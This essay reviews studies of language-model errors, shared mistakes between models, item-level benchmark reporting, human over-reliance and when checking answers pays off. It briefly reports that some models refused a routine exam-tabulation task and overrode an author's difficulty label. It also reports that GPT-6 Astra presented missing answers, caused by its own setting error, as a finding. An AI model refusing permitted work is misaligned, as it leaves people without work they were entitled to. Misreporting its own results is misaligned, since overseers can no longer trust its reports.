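One of the two asks for the chance that a woman carries the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Her mother is a carrier, so her own chance starts at 1/2, but she has three unaffected sons. A carrier has a 1/8 chance of having three unaffected sons, while a non-carrier's sons are practically always unaffected. By Bayes' rule, her chance of being a carrier falls to

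(1/2 × 1/8) / (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/9

Half of the ten answers to this question were wrong, as were half of the answers to the other, which asks for the smallest human chromosome. Students used to be taught that it was chromosome 22, but sequencing has shown that chromosome 21 contains less DNA. The researchers suggest that the models repeated the more common answer in their training data, though they didn't test this. Neither question is clearly easy for people, since many who learned the older answer might also give it, and few without training could do the carrier calculation.

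Error rates were much higher on Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions, asking each question once and without web access. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5%, and the weakest model, Command R, scored 57.7%. All 15 models got the same 95 questions right and the same five wrong. On the other 205, some models were right and others were wrong.

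Results also varied by legal area. The models averaged 81% on labour law but only 71% on procedural and administrative law. Each area had 20 to 53 questions, too few to score any one model precisely, but the models ranked in much the same order across areas. The breakdown is therefore more useful for deciding which answers to check than for choosing a model.

At least five of the ten questions that the fewest models got right provide little evidence about the models' legal ability. Two were about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another depended on a court ruling from after the models' training. The researchers judged a fourth to be ambiguous. The fifth was faulty, with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A legal assistant, a specialist and a committee had approved that question before the test, and 14 of the 15 models lost a mark on it. Two other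 questions in the ten look more like real errors by the models. Their correct options were "both" and "none", and every model chose a specific option instead.

Manrique and colleagues also asked for written answers, which other models marked against an expert's answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On the short-answer questions, nearly all models scored higher at medium complexity than at low or high complexity. The lowest-scoring task, naming the judge behind a ruling, counted as low complexity and averaged 0.24, while explaining the distinction between two legal concepts averaged 0.51. "Complexity" here measures how much legal reasoning a question needs, so a low-complexity question isn't necessarily easy. Naming the judge takes no reasoning, but few lawyers could do it from memory for an arbitrary ruling. A user may still be surprised that a model can discuss a legal distinction and then misname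 a judge.

The category of question can affect scores more than the choice of model. *Geometric Parrots* sorts its computer-generated picture puzzles into nine families. The ten commercially hosted models averaged 62.8% on physical puzzles, such as gears and stacked blocks, and 39.5% on topological ones, such as mazes. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.2% on its best family and 48.4% on its worst, a gap of 34.8 points, while the best and worst models overall were 27.6 points apart. Claude's best family contains only one kind of puzzle, which accounts for part of its range.

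The models ranked in nearly the same order within each family as they did overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. This order did not always hold on single questions. Only the seventh- and fourth-ranked models solved the two hardest published examples. The benchmark's makers report no human scores, so the results show that performance was uneven but not whether people would find the failed puzzles easy.

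### Perfect on one run, nothing on the next

A model can also fail a whole exam at once. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) uploaded a 60-question exam on hormone disorders and asked 12 models to make a table with eight details about each question, such as its type, marks, chapter and difficulty, rather than answer the questions. This is routine work for people who run medical exams. Each model did the task three times in its public web app.

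GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 each produced a perfect table on two of three runs. Neither produced anything usable on the other run, because GLM-5.1 declined to read the file and Kimi K2.6 reached a limit on tool use. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced one perfect table and refused the task twice. All three models were 100% accurate on the runs they completed, but if failed runs count as zero, the success rates were 67% for GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 and 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

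Whether a single run would have ranked these models among the best, as Zhang and colleagues argue, depends on luck. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused in two of its three runs, so a single run could have shown either result. Three runs can show that a model can fail but not how often it will, since two successes in three are compatible with almost any true success rate.

Most of these failures are also easy to notice, since the user gets a refusal or an empty page. A complete table with a changed entry is harder to catch. The exam's author had marked the first question as requiring only "awareness", the lowest of three levels. Four models changed this to "mastery", the highest. The change lowered a model's score by one question in 60, or 1.7 percentage points, so someone reading the average would hardly notice it.

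Zhang and colleagues think the models replaced the author's judgement with their own. Copying a label sounds easy for a person, so this is the closest the study comes to a confident error on an easy task. But the evidence comes from only one question, and the researchers don't report how often people make mistakes on the same task.

Marking can also create apparent errors. Doubao scored 72.8% when the researchers compared its table with the answer key character by character, and 99.4% once they ignored differences in spacing and punctuation. Without the item results, a tester might have mistaken formatting differences for a lack of ability.

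### Why a second model may repeat the error

Four models changed the same label in the same way, which matters to anyone who uses one chatbot to check another's answer. The check works well if the models fail on different questions, or at least give different wrong answers.

Suppose two models each answer 95% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, fewer than one in a thousand of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If instead they make the same mistake on 3% of the questions, and each alone gets another 2% wrong, they will agree on 96% of the questions. Of those shared answers, 3 in 96 will be wrong, so relying on agreement reduces a user's risk of error only from 5% to 3.1%.

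Disagreement is still useful in this example, because it exposes two fifths of each model's errors.

Real models share many errors. On the Colombian law questions, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure is too high if it includes questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic. A majority vote gives a better indication. The 15 models averaged 74.6%. If each had that accuracy and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, but it was right 84.3% of the time.

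Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, because Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%. But the vote beat the average model by almost ten points, so it would help a user who didn't know which model was best. They also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. This inference is weak, because if fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

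In the genetics study, five questions drew two or more wrong answers, and the wrong answers to each question were all the same. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues warn that checking with a second model may therefore offer little protection on such questions, though they call the finding exploratory. Each model answered every question in two languages, so on the three questions with two errors, a single model may have made the same mistake twice. The carrier and chromosome questions are better evidence that models share mistakes, because each drew five wrong answers. A model could give at most two of those, so at least three of the five models must have made the same mistake.

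On one of the two hardest puzzles published in *Geometric Parrots*, nine of ten models were wrong, and six of the nine answered "stay the same". The puzzle describes a change to a maze and asks what happens to the path, and "stay the same" is the answer that would follow from ignoring the change. The paper points out that a tester shouldn't count these as six independent errors, because that would make the results look more precise than they are.

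On the physics test, models often shared the same errors, but not always. More than one model made mistakes on five questions, and on three of those they all favoured the same wrong option. On the drone question, for example, GPT-5.2 always answered "impossible to determine", and Gemini 3 Pro gave that answer 40% of the time. Checking GPT-5.2's answer against Gemini 3 Flash's would usually have revealed the mistake. Students who got the question wrong most often said instead that the speed stays the same.

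Similar training data could explain why models converge on the same mistakes, and so could the tempting wrong options that exam writers deliberately include. None of the studies separates these causes. Either way, a user who checks one model's answers with another company's model may not gain much independence. In the law study, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, that comparison includes correct answers, and two highly accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right.

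### Publishing results for each item

Outsiders can study shared errors only if testers publish what each model answered. In *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) called for testers to release every system's result on every item, together with information about the item. Their paper, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, also asked researchers to break scores down by the task features that affect performance, and to design and label tests so that such breakdowns are possible.

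One of their examples is a system for detecting breast cancer that did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found, which its overall accuracy didn't show. Another is a program that classified faces as male or female. It was 90% accurate overall but wrong on 34.5% of women with darker skin, compared with 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

Burnell applied the same argument to ChatGPT's bar exam result. According to VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, he called a score in the 90th percentile "insufficient" for deciding whether to trust the system with legal work, because the report on it didn't identify the questions the model had failed. Those questions might be important or come up often.

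Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that found that only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. The analysis describes the field before chatbots, but the reasons they give for withholding results still apply. Cleaning and documenting the data takes work that earns little credit, conference papers have strict page limits, and researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish further findings first. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that breakdowns have drawbacks, since someone has to label the items and small groups can produce patterns by chance.

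As of April 2026, testers still rarely shared the individual answers behind their leaderboards, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. One exception is HELM, a Stanford project that Burnell and colleagues had already praised for publishing its item results. The position paper's own archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million answers by 444 models to over 160,000 questions. It records the exact input and settings as well as the score, so readers can tell whether two models were given the same test. Coverage ranges from 11 to 252 models per dataset.

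Such archives depend on someone outside the company running the test or on the company handing over its results. Melanie Mitchell, a co-author of the *Science* paper, acknowledged this limit in the Santa Fe Institute's *Study*, a news item about the proposal. Much AI development happens in industry, so new rules for academic papers can't cover all of it. She raised the possibility of regulators requiring particular tests, as they do for medical products.

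The main argument against releasing items is that they can leak into training data, and models can then memorise the answers. A test that took experts months of work could lose its value soon after publication.

One compromise is to publish the marks but not the questions. The public response matrix for *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the correct answer and the models' replies for its sample items but withholds the wording of the questions. Readers can check whether two models fail on the same items, but they can't judge whether a question is easy for people or faulty, because an error in the wording, such as "thirty percent (10%)", would not be visible.

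The genetics study offers some evidence on how much leaks matter. The models scored 98.4% on the questions from the published book and 97.0% on the new ones, and the statistical margin rules out a difference of more than about four points. But a model that gets 97% of new questions right can gain little from memorising old ones, so leaks could have a much larger effect on a harder test. The new questions and their answers are now public too, in the paper's supplement.

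*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that the risk is manageable and smaller than the harm from decisions based on poorly checked scores. Item results can also help detect leaks, for example when a model does much better on old public questions than on new ones of the same kind. Testers can then replace the affected items. The physics test will need replacements because Tufino and colleagues printed the drone question in full with its answer. As with the car-wash question, a tester would need a new version, with the drone flying at a different angle, to tell whether a future model has solved the problem or is repeating the published answer.

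## Studies of people who judge and use the answers

Published results for individual questions help testers and developers, but most people who use a chatbot see only its answer. They can avoid a mistake by not asking a question the model is likely to get wrong, or by reading the answer and rejecting it.

### Expecting difficulty and spotting mistakes

The *Nature* study by Zhou and colleagues included two surveys, one for each of these chances. In the first, participants estimated how hard the questions were and attempted some of them. The study based its difficulty scale on these estimates. They predicted the models' errors well on average but could not identify questions that were safe to ask.

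In the second survey, participants looked at a model's answer and marked it as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said that they were unsure. The most dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer as correct. How often this happens depends on both the model and the reader:

share of answers that are wrong and accepted = model's error rate × share of wrong answers that people accept

If a model is wrong 10% of the time and people accept half of its wrong answers, 5% of all its answers mislead them. A model that is wrong 5% of the time misleads people just as often if they accept all of its wrong answers.

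Zhou and colleagues looked for levels of difficulty at which the model rarely erred and people caught most of the errors it did make. They found such levels only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Answers to both are simple to check. Unscrambling a long string of letters can take minutes, but checking a proposed word only requires comparing the letters. Most people would need a map and population figures to check a claim about the largest city within 98 km of Altea, a town in Spain.

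A question can be hard to answer but easy to check. For many easy questions, such as how many mugs are in a picture, checking means answering the question again. That takes little effort, but people who expect the model to be right have no obvious reason to do it.

The models made more errors as the questions got harder, but participants did not reject more answers. They accepted many wrong answers to hard questions even though they could tell which questions were hard. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. Participants may instead have lacked the knowledge to judge hard answers and assumed the model was right, but they could have chosen "unsure", which makes over-reliance more likely. However, they were filling in a paid survey and lost nothing by accepting a wrong answer, so they may have been less careful than someone with money or health at stake.

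### What people infer from one answer

People also learn what to ask a model from the answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how they do this. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

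For most random pairs of questions, the second estimate was the same as the first. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, did not change people's expectations about arithmetic. To find more informative pairs, the researchers trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. It predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% after seeing a right one. Users therefore learn more from seeing a mistake than a success, but they seldom see mistakes from a very accurate model.

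Vafa and colleagues give an example of how this can make a better model less accurate in use. One model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. Someone who finds that the first model can only do arithmetic will use it only for arithmetic and get only right answers. Someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with single-variable problems too. If they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

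The second user also gets correct answers to multivariable problems, which the first user never gets. In this example, they get one extra wrong answer for every extra right one, so the second model is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

To find out whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared eight of them. They used BERT to estimate how much people would trust a model on one question after seeing its answer to another. They then scored the match between trust and results:

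score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, *b* is the person's estimate that it will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A user with a weight of α should rely on the model only when they are at least α/(1 + α) sure that it is right. This is the same relation as the one between penalty and confidence threshold in the marking scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose. The researchers divide the total by its highest possible value, so a perfect score is 1. These are the scores for four of the models:

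| | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.387 | 0.384 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

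The table supports a weaker conclusion. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. A score of 0.38 means that, on average, people would give the model about a 62% chance of being right on those questions. That is a lot of misplaced trust, but the figure is nearly the same for all eight models. GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only 0.013, which the researchers estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions.

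The score also does not account for how many questions a model gets wrong. Suppose GPT-4 fails 20 questions out of 100 and a smaller model fails 60, and people rely on about 62% of the wrong answers from each. GPT-4's users would then act on about 12 wrong answers and the smaller model's users on about 37. So the study is good evidence that people were no better at anticipating a capable model's errors than a weaker model's, but it does not show that they would have been safer with the weaker one.

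Some of the published examples involve simple questions. After people saw Llama 2 70B correctly calculate an economic quantity, they became more confident that it could work out a short sum with negative numbers, but it got the sum wrong. In another case, it correctly identified what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to say which was clearly wrong, stabbing someone in the heart or taking away a child's games for skipping school. People had inferred from one correct answer that the model could answer another question, as examiners do with students.

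### How explanations affect trust

The respondents in that survey estimated a model's chances of answering correctly before seeing its answer. In practice, people can also read what the model wrote, which might contain signs of a mistake. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well readers use such signs. In the study, 301 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

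The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants did not see. For multiple-choice questions, internal confidence was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

They measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using a figure called the AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the models' ordinary explanations:

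| | Model's internal confidence | People who read the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, academic questions | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, academic questions | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but readers received little of it. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not clearly better at judging the answers.

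People also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions probably exaggerates this result. The researchers picked questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high, so GPT-3.5 got 55% right and PaLM 2 got 50%. Participants who were used to seeing better answers would overestimate a model on such a set. But the choice of questions does not explain why they had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

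In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began "I am not sure", others "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants trusted hedged answers less and longer explanations more. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. The extra text did not help participants find mistakes. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

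The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, Steyvers and colleagues afterward selected the cases in which they happened to match, such as "I am not sure" with a low internal probability. Readers were better at judging the answers in these cases. This is a simulation, since no group of participants used a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence.

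Even then, the participants' own answers did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose an answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could sometimes tell that an answer was doubtful, but they did not know enough to choose a better one.

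A hedge could be more useful on easy questions, because most people can answer them on their own if prompted to stop and think. But this only helps if the model expresses doubt about the answers it gets wrong. If a model is nearly certain of a wrong answer, matching its wording to its internal confidence will make the mistake more persuasive.

### Consultants and GPT-4

People working in their own field should be harder to mislead than survey participants answering questions on unfamiliar subjects. The best-known test of this is an experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues first reported in 2023 and published in a journal in March 2026. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts.

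On 18 tasks that GPT-4 could handle, such as developing ideas for new products, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and finished them 25.1% faster. The quality of their work was also about 40% higher, according to *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the experiment.

Another task required the consultants to combine figures from a spreadsheet with information from interviews. The designers chose it because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI. The average drop was about 19 percentage points, so consultants with AI were roughly 23% less likely to answer correctly.

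These consultants were working on a familiar kind of problem, and many would have solved it without help. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the consultants relied on AI too much, because the task gave no obvious sign that GPT-4 would fail.

The designers deliberately picked a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the experiment does not show how often AI misleads consultants in their daily work. The task was also not easy, as 15.5% of the consultants without AI failed it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the specific tasks where it helped or did harm are of historical interest.

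### Newer models at work

Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, thinks the unevenness has changed. After using Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, he wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, November 2026) that the model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that this is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

Two weeks later, Google's Humanity's First Exam reported that the same model gave at least one wrong answer in about a quarter of the exam's families of easy questions. Both reports can be accurate, because Google's researchers chose questions that earlier models had failed, while Mollick described the model's performance on work he had chosen. A rare error is also easy to miss in personal use. If a model fails one easy question in 500, someone who asks it 200 of them has a 67% chance of seeing no mistakes.

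Epoch AI, which produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, has tested models on its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The next month, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two newer ones that lead the index.

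Only some of the failures that Epoch describes were simple. In the clearest example of a simple failure, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models in a pilot experiment. It set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A person who noticed the error could have corrected it in a moment, but GPT-6 Astra reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities.

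The other failures were matters of judgement. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart with far too much information, although it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow. Models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

The false finding was the simplest mistake in this case and the one a busy reader was most likely to miss. An editor can see at a glance that a chart is cluttered, but a reader has to check the individual runs to discover that a plausible conclusion is wrong.

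The 65% figure is an average over requirements of very different difficulty, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading it as 65% of the way to automation. They also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average low, as it does on the exams. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work, but some charts are still unacceptable, so someone has to decide whether to check every one.

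### When an answer is worth checking

That decision depends on how often the model is wrong, what a mistake costs and how much effort it takes to check. Let *p* be the error rate for a kind of question, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *c* the cost of checking one answer. Without a check, the expected loss per answer is *p* × *L*. If checking finds and corrects every error, it replaces that loss with a fixed cost of *c*. So it is worth checking when

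p × L > c, or p > c/L

Suppose a wrong answer costs 500 and a check costs 5, in any currency. The threshold is 5/500, or an error rate of 1%.

Suppose a company uses a model to look up product details in documents and to count items in photographs of deliveries. The model is wrong on 0.2% of lookups and 4% of counts, and the expected loss is 1 per lookup and 20 per count. The company should therefore check the counts but not the lookups.

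A company that knows only the average error rate will get this wrong. These are the total costs for 1,000 answers with two different mixes of work:

| | Average error rate | Check nothing | Check everything | Check only the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 lookups, 500 counts | 2.1% | 10,500 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 900 lookups, 100 counts | 0.58% | 2,900 | 5,000 | 1,400 |

In the first row, the average is above 1%, so the company checks everything and wastes 2,000 on the lookups. In the second row, the average is below 1%, so it checks nothing and loses an extra 1,500 on miscounted deliveries. The average crosses 1% when counts make up about 21% of the work, but the right policy is the same above and below that share.

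The rule assumes that checking works, and the surveys give good reasons to doubt it. If a check catches only a share *d* of the errors, it is worth doing when

p × d × L > c

For the counts, that means the checker has to catch at least a quarter of the mistakes. A second model may be a cheap checker, but models often share errors. If it catches only two fifths of the mistakes, the threshold rises from 1% to 2.5%. A checker can also replace right answers with wrong ones, and if it does this more often than it corrects mistakes, checking does harm even if it is free. When participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues overruled the model, they lowered accuracy on those questions from 39% to 33%.

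People can check answers to easy questions much more easily than answers to hard ones, because they usually know the answer or can see it. The check also takes little effort. If a second look at a photograph takes 0.5 units of effort instead of 5, the threshold for checking falls to 0.1%, so looking again is worthwhile even at an error rate of 0.2%. But people may judge the risk by how hard the question seems. Someone who assumes that counting boxes must be as safe as looking up a product will skip a check whose benefit would have far exceeded the effort.

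To use the rule, the company also needs an error rate for each kind of question. When mistakes are expensive, a short trial cannot measure that rate precisely enough. If a wrong answer cost 50,000 instead of 500, the error-rate threshold for a check costing 5 would be 0.01%, and the company would need about 30,000 answers without an error before it could safely stop checking.
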